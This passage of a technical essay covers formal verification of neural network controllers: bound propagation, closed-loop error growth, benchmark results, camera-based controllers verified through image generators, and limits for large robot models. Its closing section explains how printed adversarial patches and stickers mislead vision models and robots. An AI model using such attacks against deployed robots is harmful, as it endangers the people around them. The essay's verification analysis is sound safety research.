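If the robot is 0.8 metres to the right of the target, the first neuron outputs 0.8, the second outputs 0, and the robot moves 0.4 metres to the left. If it is 0.8 metres to the left, it moves 0.4 metres to the right. Each step halves the distance to the target, so a robot that starts within a metre is within 0.5 metres after one step and within a millimetre after ten.

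A person can see this at a glance, but a general tool has to work it out from the weights. Bound propagation does so by passing upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer to enclose all its possible outputs. The simplest version uses plain intervals:

1. *x* lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−*x*).
2. *u* therefore lies between −0.5 and 0.5.
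3. *x*′ = *x* + *u* therefore lies between −1.5 and 1.5.

This interval is correct but three times too wide. The last line includes the case where *x* = 1 and *u* = 0.5, although the network only outputs 0.5 when *x* = −1. The next step then starts from ±1.5 metres, and the interval grows by a factor of 1.5 every time. After ten steps it is about ±58 metres, while the real robot is within a millimetre of the target. If there is a wall two metres away, this method can't rule out a crash from the second step on.

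### Linear bounds

Linear bounds are tighter because they keep the connection between *x* and *u*. CROWN, the best-known method of this kind, encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the formulas. If *x* lies between −*r* and *r*, then

*αx* ≤ ReLU(*x*) ≤ (*x* + *r*)/2

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve. The lower line is valid for any slope *α* between 0 and 1. With *α* = ½, the rail robot's network satisfies

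*u* ≤ −0.5 · *x*/2 + 0.5 · (−*x* + *r*)/2 = −*x*/2 + *r*/4

and so *x*′ ≤ *x*/2 + *r*/4. The right-hand side is largest at *x* = *r*, where it equals 0.75*r*. The lower bound is −0.75*r* by symmetry. The enclosure now shrinks by a factor of 0.75 per step and reaches about ±0.056 metres after ten. That is still 58 times too wide, but it easily rules out the wall.

With a slope of *α* = 0, the enclosure doesn't shrink, while with *α* = 1 it halves at each step, which is exact. In a larger network no single choice is exact, so tools tune the slopes with the same kind of gradient method used to train networks.

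For a deep network, the tool works backwards from the output. To find a lower bound, it starts with the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons. It replaces each neuron with its lower line if the weight is positive and its upper line if the weight is negative. It then writes the result in terms of the layer before, and repeats this until only the input is left. This gives one linear function that lies below the network's output everywhere in the input box, and its minimum is at a corner of the box. Li and colleagues estimate that this takes about as much computation as one backward pass in training. However, the tool needs the range of a neuron's input to draw that neuron's lines, and the way to get the tightest range is to run the whole procedure again for that neuron.

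### Branch-and-bound

Branch-and-bound cuts the problem into pieces when the bounds are too loose to settle the question. The tool first computes bounds for the whole input box. It stops if the bounds prove the requirement or if it finds an input that breaks the requirement. Otherwise, it splits the box in two and repeats the process on each half. Li and colleagues report that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

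In the rail example, one split at zero is enough. When *x* is positive, the first neuron is always on and the second is always off, so the lines coincide with the ReLU curves and *x*′ = *x*/2 exactly. The result is the same when *x* is negative. Splitting doesn't fix plain intervals, though, because they still leave out the relation between *x* and *u*.

| Method | Enclosure after 1 step | After 10 steps |
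|---|---|---|
| True range | ±0.5 m | ±0.001 m |
| Plain intervals | ±1.5 m | ±58 m |
| Plain intervals, split at zero | ±1 m | ±1 m |
| Linear bounds, *α* = ½ | ±0.75 m | ±0.056 m |
| Linear bounds, split at zero | ±0.5 m | ±0.001 m |

A tool can also split on a neuron, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear function that standard software checks quickly. But 500 neurons that are not yet fixed have 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵⁰.

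No known method avoids this kind of growth in every case, because the exact problem is NP-complete. This means that a fast general method for it would also solve a large family of famously hard problems. One of these is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false makes a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*" all true. A ReLU network can encode any such list:

- Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. Two neurons compute ReLU(*a* − ½) + ReLU(½ − *a*), which reaches its maximum of ½ only if *a* is exactly 0 or 1.
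- Each clause becomes one neuron. For the clause above it computes 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − (1 − *c*)), which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false.
- The output is the sum of all these terms.

With *n* variables and *m* clauses, the output can reach *m* + *n*/2 only if some choice of values for the variables makes every clause true. A fast way to decide, for any network, whether its output can reach a given value would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly. The problem is no harder than NP-complete, because running the network on a proposed failing input is an easy way to check it.

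This describes the worst case, and trained controllers can be much easier to verify. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) analysed a controller with 500 neurons that steers a simple model of a car. Because the car started from a narrow range of states, the first pass left only seven neurons unsettled, with 128 possible combinations.

### How errors compound in a closed loop

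Checking a network in isolation means computing its bounds once. In a closed loop, each enclosure is the starting set for the next step, so any overestimate in one step carries into the next.

On the rail, the controller multiplies the true range by 0.5 at each step. Plain intervals overestimate each step by a factor of 3 and linear bounds by a factor of 1.5, so the enclosure is multiplied by 1.5 per step with plain intervals and by 0.75 with linear bounds. It settles only if this combined factor is below 1. A controller that pulls the robot strongly towards its target can therefore compensate for fairly loose bounds.

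Fast controllers leave much less room for loose bounds. Suppose a controller acts 50 times per second and reduces the error by 1% each time. If the bounds are 2% too wide at every step, the enclosure grows by about 1% per step and after 20 seconds is about 17,000 times its starting width. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, suspect that this effect occurs in a benchmark where a controller balances a pole on a cart and acts every 0.02 seconds. Most tools failed on it, and the one that succeeded did so only after its developers cut the starting range of every variable to 40% of the original.

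The breakdown can be sudden. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tests an oscillator whose damping changes smoothly between two levels through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that many networks also use. The usual method replaces the sigmoid with a Taylor polynomial, which is most accurate near one point. The paper's method uses a Chebyshev polynomial, which spreads the error over the whole range. The Taylor enclosure was 2.7 times as large as the Chebyshev one after 17 steps and 30 times as large after 21, and the Taylor calculation failed at step 22. The Chebyshev method proved the system safe for all 100 steps.

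The shape of the enclosure also matters. Suppose the true set of positions is a square and the motion turns it by 45 degrees at each step. An upright box around the turned square has sides 1.41 times as long. If the tool turns each box and draws a new one around it, the enclosure is 16 times as wide after eight steps, although the square is back where it started. Some tools use more flexible shapes that turn with the set, but these take more computation. Others carry the linear bounds back to the starting state instead of drawing a new box at every step.

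Sometimes a certificate avoids the compounding altogether. Linear bounds with *α* = ½ show that one step takes the rail robot from anywhere within ±1 metre to somewhere within ±0.75 metres. The second range lies inside the first, so the robot can never leave ±1 metre, and no further steps need checking. Lyapunov functions extend this idea. Such a function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and smaller after every step, rather like the height of a ball rolling into a bowl. Li and colleagues show how to check these conditions with the same linear bounds and splitting. But a household robot gets a new target with every request, so one function would probably not be enough.

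### What current tools can prove

Researchers compare their tools each year in ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition with a category for neural network controllers. The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) covers the 2025 edition. In September 2026, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett tested a new tool, CLIPPER, on 12 instances from that edition.

CLIPPER combines the network and the equations of motion into one long calculation and passes linear bounds through both. When the bounds are too loose, it can split either a state variable or a neuron, choosing the split it estimates will help most. It works in discrete time, treating motion as a series of jumps, one per control step.

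CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 instances. It certified six of the eight whose specifications hold and computed the reachable sets for the four whose specifications fail. No tool in the comparison solved the remaining two, a quadrotor drone and a docking spacecraft. The next best tool, CORA, solved eight.

The 2026 competition used continuous time, where the robot also moves between control steps. The table shows the eight instances in CLIPPER's comparison whose specifications hold. The computing times come from different machines, so only large differences are meaningful.

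| System | State variables | Hidden neurons | Simulated time | CLIPPER, discrete time | CORA, continuous time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 100 | 5 s | 0.5 s | 3.2 s |
| Cart on a spring | 4 | 300 | 20 s | 0.7 s | 9 s |
| Simple car | 4 | 500 | 10 s | 79 s | 8 s |
| Turning a rigid body | 6 | 192 | 3 s | 3.5 s | 5.2 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 128 | 6 s | 865 s | 412 s |
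| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 128 | 6 s | 106 s | 2.3 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 5 s | not solved | 33 s |
| Docking spacecraft | 4 | 512 | 40 s | not solved | not solved |

Existing tools can therefore verify the quadrotor, which has to climb to about one metre from a range of starting positions and speeds. CORA took 33 seconds to prove in continuous time that it does. CROWN-Reach also succeeded, but it took nearly an hour and had to divide the starting range into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting range 100 times narrower in each of the six variables that vary.

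The number of state variables alone is a poor guide to how hard a system is to verify. The docking spacecraft has only four, and its equations of motion are linear, but no tool has verified it for the full set of starting states. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the specification, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other craft. The margin is also small. In the worst starting case, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 metres per second where the limit is 0.403, so an enclosure that overstates the speed by 2% is too loose to prove the property. JuliaReach did prove it after its developers halved the range of starting speeds.

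The two controllers for the obstacle task have the same architecture and differ only in training. The robust one was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the ordinary one, and JuliaReach could verify only the robust one. This supports Omohundro's point about designing systems so that their behaviour can be proved, although the evidence comes from a very small system of 128 neurons.

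The way a model handles time can change whether a controller meets its specification. One benchmark asks a controller to bring a pendulum within a range of angles after half a second and keep it there. In CLIPPER's discrete-time version, the controller fails. When the pendulum moves continuously and the controller acts every 0.05 seconds, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all prove that it succeeds. When the controller acts continuously, which is how the tool immrax models it, it fails.

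The field is moving slowly. Sasaki and colleagues report that the four tools that returned in 2026 verified essentially the same instances as the year before. The most notable change was speed. JuliaReach, for example, cut one proof from 40 minutes to 14.

### Few variables, many steps

These results make it possible to separate what physics contributes to verification from what it costs.

Physical grounding does make these proofs easier. A controller that reads the state has at most 12 inputs in these benchmarks, so a tool can split the box of starting states instead of working through combinations of neurons. CROWN-Reach needed only 1,024 pieces for the quadrotor. Narrow physical ranges also fix most neurons as active or inactive before any splitting starts, as they did for the simple car.

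But physics also requires the tool to enclose the equations of motion and to repeat the whole calculation at every step, neither of which is necessary when verifying a network in isolation. In CLIPPER's runs, most of the slack came from the equations of motion. The tool never split a neuron, because splitting a state variable always had a larger expected benefit.

More complex robots also lose the advantage of having few variables. If a tool halved the range of each variable once, the two-armed robot with 28 variables would have 2²⁸, or about 268 million, pieces to check. The benchmarks also cover short periods, most of them between 1 and 20 seconds and the longest 40. None of these systems has to handle objects.

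### The gap between these networks and a VLA

Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) observe in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that the complexity that makes learned robot controllers useful also seems to limit how confident anyone can be in them. The competition's networks are far smaller than π0.7, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. The largest controller that CLIPPER certified, for the cart on a spring, has three hidden layers of 100 neurons, or about 21,000 parameters. π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters, roughly 240,000 times as many, and its action expert alone has about 41,000 times as many.

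Linear bounds get looser from layer to layer, which may be a bigger obstacle than the computation needed for one pass. In Xie and Alanwar's tests on small random networks, even the better of their two methods gave an output range 1.4 to 1.6 times the true one after two to four layers. Llama 2, the language model inside OpenVLA, has 32 layers, each more complicated than the layers in those tests. Sasaki and colleagues note that tools can analyse some larger networks in isolation, but a VLA would have to go through the loop many times.

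A VLA also contains calculations that these small controllers lack, most importantly attention, which combines information from different words and image patches in a transformer. An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, which linear bounds can represent exactly, but attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. If two such quantities can each range from −1 to 1, the standard linear bounds allow their product to be anything from −1 to 1 at the point where both are zero, although the true product there is 0. This gap shrinks quickly as the ranges narrow, but processing 1,000 words and patches takes a million of these products for every attention head, and each layer has many heads.

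Attention then turns scores into shares that add up to one using softmax, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. If a tool bounds the exponentials loosely, the lower bound on the sum can fall below zero, and the division then gives no useful bound. Xie and Alanwar avoid this by rewriting softmax with logarithms. In a test with three scores, linear bounds enclosed an area 6.3 times as large as the true one, and their degree-eight polynomials reduced this to 1.3 times. So sound methods for attention exist, and α,β-CROWN supports softmax too, but it is not yet known whether the bounds stay useful across a whole VLA.

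π0.7's action expert produces actions in five steps, which makes verification harder still. A verifier would have to pass bounds through the same network five times, feeding each result into the next pass. These passes form a loop inside the robot's control loop, and the looseness of the bounds compounds in both.

For a robot with 14 joint and gripper positions and chunks of 50 targets, the expert's starting noise consists of 700 numbers. If these follow a normal distribution, no finite box contains every possible draw. A box that extends five standard deviations in each direction misses about one draw in 2,500. Since the robot draws new noise two or three times per second, a draw would fall outside the box roughly every quarter of an hour. Developers could solve this by cutting off extreme values or fixing the noise in advance, though fixing it might make the robot perform worse.

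Different noise can also lead to quite different movements. Suppose some draws send the arm safely to the left of a cup and others send it safely to the right. Any single convex shape, such as a box, that encloses both paths also contains a path straight through the cup, so the tool can't prove that the arm will miss the cup. The tool has to separate the two groups of draws first, which means splitting the space of 700 noise numbers in the right place.

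VLAs that output action tokens have a similar difficulty. They usually choose the token with the highest score, so a tiny change in the input can switch the choice. The networks in one ARCH-COMP benchmark choose among nine instructions for a pilot in the same way, and the CORA and JuliaReach developers both had to write a special algorithm for it. CROWN-Reach checks at each step that only one instruction can have the highest score. A VLA with 256 bins for each motor command has far more near-ties. Most are harmless, because neighbouring bins differ by a fraction of a millimetre. But the tool still has to follow every token that might have the highest score, and each token affects the ones after it.

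Memory, such as π0.7's earlier camera frames, makes the problem larger. Zhang and Xu's *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) studies small networks with a different kind of memory, which carry internal values from one step to the next. One way to verify these networks is to unroll them into a single network without memory, but that network grows rapidly with the number of steps. Another is to replace them with a smaller approximation, but its errors can accumulate until the result is inconclusive. Zhang and Xu's method avoids unrolling and lets the user trade accuracy for speed by choosing how many neurons to treat exactly.

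Issuing several actions at once makes a proof easier in one way and harder in two. With 15 or 25 targets per run, ten minutes of work needs between 1,200 and 2,000 runs of π0.7 instead of 30,000, which leaves fewer chances for slack in the network's bounds to compound. But each run produces 210 to 350 numbers that matter, which together describe one smooth movement. If a tool bounds each number separately, its enclosure also includes jerky zigzags that the network would never produce. The tool also has to show that every chunk of actions is safe even if someone moves the cup just after the chunk begins.

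## When the controller sees through a camera

The controllers in the competition receive the robot's exact position and speed. A VLA receives pictures instead, and even a small 224-by-224-pixel colour picture contains 150,528 numbers. Halving the range of each number once would give 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ pieces, so a tool cannot split pixels the way it splits positions and speeds.

Premise 4 could help, because the scene, the light and the camera mounting determine the picture and take far fewer numbers to describe. Under the premise, a function *h* from those numbers to pictures exists, but nobody can write *h* down for a real camera. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an aircraft that steers itself along a runway by camera. To verify its controller directly, an engineer would have to define every grid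 of pixels that looks like a runway.

Researchers have tried four substitutes for that definition: small changes to every pixel, movements of known objects, a limit on the error in the perceived state, and a second network that generates the images.

### Changes to pixels and movements of objects

The simplest description of the possible images starts with one photograph and lets every pixel change slightly, say by up to 3% of the range from black to white. Bound propagation computes a range that contains the network's outputs for all these images. If that range is narrow, the engineer has proved that such faint noise cannot change the robot's action much at that moment. Most work of this kind concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to make a network give a wrong output.

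A limit on how much each pixel can change describes movement badly. If the camera's view shifts by one pixel, a pixel at the edge of a white cup on a black table goes from black to white. A 3% limit excludes the shifted picture, and a limit wide enough to include it lets every pixel take any value, so it again includes all the coloured static.

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, make this objection and describe the movements themselves. Their method cuts a simulated scene into objects and gives each object a rule for how it moves in the picture. One test system is an arm with two jointed links. If the first joint's angle lies between 45 and 50 degrees, the method computes upper and lower bounds on each pixel's value, both linear functions of that angle. It then layers the objects into one picture and passes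 the bounds through the controller and the equations of motion. The result encloses every state that the simulated arm can reach in the next step.

On three simple simulated tasks, the enclosures stayed useful for several steps with pictures of up to 100 by 100 pixels. For the two-link arm, bounding a picture of that size took about 26 seconds per step. One advantage of the method is that it uses explicit rules instead of a learned picture generator that might be wrong. However, someone has to know every object in advance and supply its outline and rule of movement. The formulas also allow for brightness and contrast, but the experiments kept both fixed. A rule that rotates and shifts a flat outline also cannot produce the back of a mug when it turns round.

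### A bound on the error of the perceived state

Many vision systems estimate the state from the picture and then pass the estimate to a simple control rule. An engineer can leave the pictures out of the proof and bound the error of the estimate instead. Lin and colleagues do this with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. They treat the perceived state as the true state plus an error within a fixed range, and assume the error always takes the worst value in that range.

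Lin and colleagues tested the method on the taxiing aircraft, which rolls at 5 metres per second along a runway that extends 10 metres to each side of the centreline. A network uses pictures from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance and angle from the centreline. They chose error ranges wide enough to cover 99.68% of the network's errors on simulated test pictures. They proved that if the errors stay within those ranges, an aircraft starting on the centreline stays on the runway for 20 seconds. The calculation took at most two seconds on a graphics processor. When the ranges were widened to cover 99.7% of the errors, the proof failed with the same steering rule settings but succeeded with others.

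The remaining 0.32% adds up over many pictures. If the controller takes one picture per second and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 pictures produces an error outside the range is 6%. One such error may well do no harm, but the proof doesn't cover a run that contains one. Errors in consecutive pictures are probably related, though, so a confusing patch of tarmac could cause several in a row.

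Still, the worst-case calculation finds dangers that random simulations miss. In a second case, a rover drives in the dark and becomes less certain of its position the longer its headlights are off. Even 10,000 simulations from each starting state missed many of the dangerous states that the calculation identified.

The approach needs an explicit estimate of the state, so it does not transfer easily to a VLA. π0.7 outputs joint targets but no estimate of where the cup is, so an engineer has no estimation error to bound.

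### Generated pictures of a runway

A perception surrogate is a mathematical model that replaces the camera and produces the images possible in each state. Katz and colleagues introduced the version that later work builds on, also for the taxiing aircraft. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns a state and a few random numbers, called latents, into an image. The discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator cannot distinguish from real ones.

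After training, only the generator is needed. Katz and colleagues connected its output to the controller's input, making a single network that takes the aircraft's two state variables and two latents as inputs. The latents account for differences between pictures taken in the same state, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. Because the pixels are now an intermediate layer, verification tools for controllers that read the state can handle the combined network.

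They divided the states into 16,384 cells and bounded the steering angle in each. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway, heading within 10 degrees of the runway's direction, it reaches a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. This holds for any sequence of images the generator can produce from latents in the chosen range.

Katz and colleagues had to shrink colour frames of 200 by 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 by 16, which reduced each frame from 216,000 numbers to 128. All 10,000 training images came from a flight simulator and showed the same 200 metres of one runway. The generator produced flawed images when its latents were near the ends of their range, so the proof covers only the middle 80% of each latent's range. Since the latents have no physical meaning, it is hard to say which runway conditions, if any, this restriction excluded.

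To check the generator, they computed how far each training picture was from the nearest picture it could produce. This check is useful because a generator can miss part of the scene. Another generator, which they trained differently, seemed to draw only the stretches between the centreline's dashes, so a proof based on it would have been mathematically valid but would have left out much of the runway. Because the check compares the generator with its own training pictures, it cannot reveal what both lack, such as rain.

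### Emergency braking

The second standard case is a car that approaches a stopped vehicle and must brake in time. The state is the distance, from 0 to 60 metres, and the speed, from 0 to 30 metres per second. A network estimates the distance from a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, and a second network sets the brakes 20 times per second. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) divides the states into 10,000 cells and replaces the camera with a GAN.

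At first they could not prove a single cell safe, even for a barely moving car 59 metres from the obstacle. The problem came from the cells, which are 0.6 metres long. A car moving at 0.1 metres per second covers only half a centimetre between two actions, but the tool records only which cells the car might be in, so after one step it has to include the next cell as well. The following step starts from the whole of that cell, so the enclosure grows again. Within five seconds it reaches the obstacle.

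Cai and colleagues reduced this error by unrolling, or treating two or three steps as one calculation and rounding to cells only at the end. With three steps, they proved 2,669 cells safe. Simulations found collisions from another 3,463, and 3,868 remained undecided. On the taxiing problem, unrolling two steps and tracking how the steering depends on the state shrank the final region from 661 cells to 240. That calculation took almost 4,000 hours of computing, compared with 51 for a single step.

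A slower controller was easier to verify. When the car acted 10 times per second, 7.4% of the cells stayed open, compared with 38.7% for the faster controller, although slightly more cells led to collisions. The car moves further between actions, so rounding to cells matters less. Engineers who want a proof therefore have some reason to use the slower controller, even though it performs slightly worse.

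Cai and colleagues also prove this result only for cases where each of the generator's four latents is between −0.01 and 0.01. They list the latents as draws from a standard normal distribution, whose values are typically around 1 in size, so all four fall in that range in only about four in a billion random draws. The proofs therefore probably cover little more than one picture for each distance.

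### Removing the random inputs

If latents have no clear meaning, one response is to drop them. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) use a deterministic world model, a network that generates exactly one image for each state. They argue that latents make a GAN produce far more images than the camera would, which loosens every later bound. On braking and three simple control tasks, their model's images were closer to the real ones than a GAN's, and the final bounds were 1.9 to 69 times narrower.

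Part of that gain comes from proving less, because a proof with one picture per state does not cover changes in lighting. Geng and colleagues also train the model so that the controller responds to the model's pictures as it does to the originals, which makes sense because only differences that affect the controller matter. But they found that putting too much weight on this goal makes the pictures much less accurate, and the model then fits one particular controller rather than the camera.

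In their measurements, most of the slack for controllers that read the state came from the equations of motion. With a camera, the picture generator and controller together caused between 67% and 78% of the slack on average, and this share grew with the size of the starting set. Splitting the set along the variable that most changed the controller's actions reduced the slack a good deal.

### A world model with physical inputs

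Latents can also stand for something physical. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, take this route. They write one step of the loop as a set:

next(*x*) = { *x* + *δ* · ( *F*(*x*) + *B* · *π*(*g*(*x*, *z*)) + *w* ) : *z* in *Z*, *w* in *W* }

The surrogate *g* replaces the camera *h*, and the latents *z* replace the lighting and similar conditions. *F* describes how the state changes without the controller, *B* determines which variables the controller's action affects, *w* is a disturbance and *δ* is the length of a step. The result is a set because each *z* gives a different picture and perhaps a different action. If *g* returned *x*, the controller would read the exact state, so methods for such controllers also apply here. The specification requires every trajectory to reach a goal, here a speed of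 zero, without entering the unsafe set, here a distance of zero.

In the colour version of the braking problem, *z* is a single number, the height of the sun between 0 and 90 degrees. The state determines the shapes in the picture, and the sun's height rescales and shifts the colours. *Z* is therefore a range of conditions that an engineer can specify, and the proof covers all of it. It even allows the sun to jump from the horizon to directly overhead between two frames, a faster change than the controller would face in reality.

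The procedure divides the states into cells and tries progressively more expensive methods on each:

1. It simulates 5,000 random combinations of starting state and latents. If one of them ends in a collision, it marks the cell unsafe.
2. Otherwise it computes forward reachable sets step by step, tunes the slopes of the linear bounds, and cuts the cell into as many as 36 pieces if the bounds are too loose.
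3. It unrolls several steps into one calculation for the pieces that are still open.
4. Finally, it works backwards from the collision. If the forward set at some step contains no state that can lead to a collision in the remaining time, the piece is safe.

Akinwande and colleagues first ran the procedure on the grey GAN from Cai and colleagues. It decided every cell, including the 38% that had been open, proving 6,536 safe and finding a collision from each of the other 3,464. One collision is enough to mark a cell unsafe, so an unsafe cell may also contain safe states. Working backwards settled 3,774 of the safe cells. Unrolling settled only three, and Akinwande and colleagues do not yet know why.

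| Braking system | Safe | Unsafe | Open | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN, 20 actions per second, Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374, reported for 10 actions per second |
| Grey GAN, 20 actions per second, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour GAN, 10 actions per second, Cai and colleagues | 5,707 | 3,517 | 776 | 3,609 |
| Colour world model, 20 actions per second, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 so far |

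The procedure has decided 82% of the colour version. Nearly all of the undecided cells are still unanalysed, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours, or five months on one GPU. They say the colour version has no earlier results, which is true only at 20 actions per second. They do not claim that their proofs hold despite rounding errors in the software that computes the bounds.

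For the colour result, they replaced the original vision network, which uses attention, with a simpler convolutional one. In a test with ten GPU-hours per network, they verified 120 cells with the convolutional network, 55 with an attention network of similar size, and 10 with an attention network as large as the original. But the large attention network estimates distance with an average error of 17 centimetres, compared with 38 for the convolutional network. The large network has 1.73 million parameters, and π0.7, which also relies on attention, has almost 3,000 times as many.

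### How much the camera matters in these results

The cell counts make the vision problem look closer to solved than it is, because the stopping-distance formula determines the result for many cells without the network or the camera. In the braking model, the car decelerates at 2.53 metres per second squared even when the network does not brake, and at 7.93 at most. By the formula, roughly 3,800 of the 10,000 cells are therefore safe whatever the network does, and about 3,300 contain states from which even full braking is too late. The result depends on the network in only about 2,900.

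Cai and colleagues proved 2,669 cells safe at 20 actions per second, fewer than a person could prove safe by hand. The complete grey result is an advance by this measure, since about 2,700 of its safe cells are safe only because the network brakes. The colour result is weaker than 82% suggests. The open cells probably lie mostly where the network matters, and if they do, more than half of that region is still open.

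### From generated pictures to a real camera

All these proofs are about the surrogate. To carry one over to the real camera, an engineer needs a further condition, which Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, state precisely. For every state *x* and all surrounding conditions *e*, there must be some latent *z* with

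‖ *h*(*x*, *e*) − *g*(*x*, *z*) ‖ ≤ *ε*

In words, every picture the camera can take lies within *ε* of one the surrogate can generate. If the engineer verifies the controller on the generated pictures with a margin of *ε* around each, the guarantee holds for the real camera. The proof again allows for a small change to every pixel, but that change now covers only the surrogate's errors.

Ma and colleagues assume that the condition holds. No experiment could establish it, because it concerns every picture the camera could take. Experiments can only measure the error on a sample, as Akinwande and colleagues did with 2,487 simulated frames held out of training. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the colour world model had a typical error of 0.118, compared with 0.191 for the GAN. Its structural similarity score, where 1 means identical, was 0.823, compared with 0.489 for the GAN. It has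 28,591 parameters, compared with the GAN's 3.86 million. The comparison favours the world model somewhat, because it received the true height of the sun for each frame while the GAN's latents stayed at the centre of their range.

An error of 0.118 is still about 12% of the range from black to white, and *ε* would probably have to be at least that large. The taxiing and braking proofs described above don't include such a margin, and might well fail if they did. The "real" frames in both cases also came from simulators, so even a perfect surrogate would only have reproduced simulated images.

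Ma and colleagues did test a physical robot, a one-tenth-scale car that follows lanes in a miniature city. They adapted a generator to it using 400 photographs and recorded the car's position in each by hand. Their guarantee covers every latent in the generator's range, but it is only probabilistic over the car's starting states. They checked 2,000 random starting states, and even if all of them pass, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that at least 97% of starts are safe. The pictures were again grey and 8 by 16 pixels.

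### A kitchen with unfamiliar objects

A runway and a stopped car suit this approach because two numbers describe nearly everything that matters in the picture. A kitchen with one known cup needs 45 numbers by the earlier count. Cai and colleagues warn that computing time may grow exponentially beyond two state variables. The complete grey braking result took about 0.1 GPU-hours per cell. At that rate, four state variables with 100 divisions each would take over a thousand years on one GPU. Clever splitting reduces this a lot, but Geng and colleagues still left 56% of a four-variable braking problem unresolved after their 800-second time limit. That problem covered only two seconds of driving and a narrow range of distances and speeds.

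Unfamiliar objects raise a different difficulty. A known cup adds 12 numbers to the state, but an unknown object also has a shape, a colour and a surface, and no short list of numbers with known ranges covers everything people keep in drawers. The surrogate would need latents for these properties, and evidence that every object that might turn up corresponds to some setting of those latents. It would also have to show glass, steam and the cook's shadow. Geng and colleagues expect their model to struggle with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting, both of which are found in most kitchens.

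A larger world model could probably generate such scenes. The colour braking model was trained on 150 simulated drives in one town, and the video models that companies now build into robots are trained on far more varied material. But the verifier has to pass bounds through the surrogate as well as the controller. The colour GAN with 3.86 million parameters already produced a problem too large for the memory of an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre processors, and π0.7's picture generator has 14 billion parameters. Its random inputs also have no physical meaning, so the owner could not tell which kitchens a proof over a box of those inputs covers.

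A small surrogate for one place seems more realistic. Akinwande and colleagues trained theirs in about 30 seconds, so a company could make one for each workstation where the objects, lamps and camera stay put. If the controller is small enough, the company could then run the months of computing needed for a proof for that workstation. The proof would no longer hold once someone put a new object on the table, and robot foundation models are meant for places where that happens all the time.

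Better world models should help with finding failures before they help with proving safety. Akinwande and colleagues cite work in which failures found in a world model also occurred on real systems. An engineer can test a predicted collision by recreating it with the real robot under controlled conditions. No equivalent experiment exists for a proof of safety, because the engineer would have to show that the surrogate covers every image the camera could produce.

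## Images and objects made to mislead the robot

A surrogate trained on ordinary footage covers a workstation as it normally looks, but not after someone has left a printed picture on the table to confuse the robot. Such pictures are physical adversarial examples, and current VLAs are very sensitive to them.

Adversarial examples work because a picture contains so many numbers. Suppose a network added up the 150,528 numbers in a small colour picture, each between 0 and 1 and given a plus or minus sign. Random noise that changes every number by 0.01 mostly cancels out and typically changes the total by about 4. An attacker who knows the signs can make every change move the total in the same direction, changing it by about 1,500. Both pictures look equally grainy to a person. Real networks are not this simple, but over small changes they behave similarly enough for the attack to work.

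### What a printed picture has to survive

An attacker who can't alter the camera's data has to put something in the room, such as a printed image. The image can use only colours that a printer can reproduce, and it has to keep misleading the robot as the light changes, as the gripper hides part of it and as the robot's wrist camera passes over it at an angle.

Printed images and stickers can fool image classifiers. In 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio photographed printed adversarial images with a phone, and many still fooled the classifier. In 2017, Brown and colleagues made a sticker that caused a classifier to label a banana as a toaster. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier labeled it a speed limit sign in images taken from a moving car.

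These physical demands help a verifier less than one might hope. A typical patch in work on VLAs covers 50 by 50 pixels of a 224-by-224 picture, about 5% of the area, so the attacker has no direct control over the other 95%. But the patch still has 7,500 colour values, while the kitchen with one known cup needed only 45 numbers, and the methods for cameras already struggled with four. Strictly speaking, premise 4 still holds because the patch is part of the physical scene, but the scene no longer has a short description.

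Limits on printing make little difference here. If a printer could reproduce only half the range of each colour, the set of possible patches would shrink by a factor of 2⁷⁵⁰⁰, but the verifier would still have to pass 7,500 ranges through the network, each half as wide as before.

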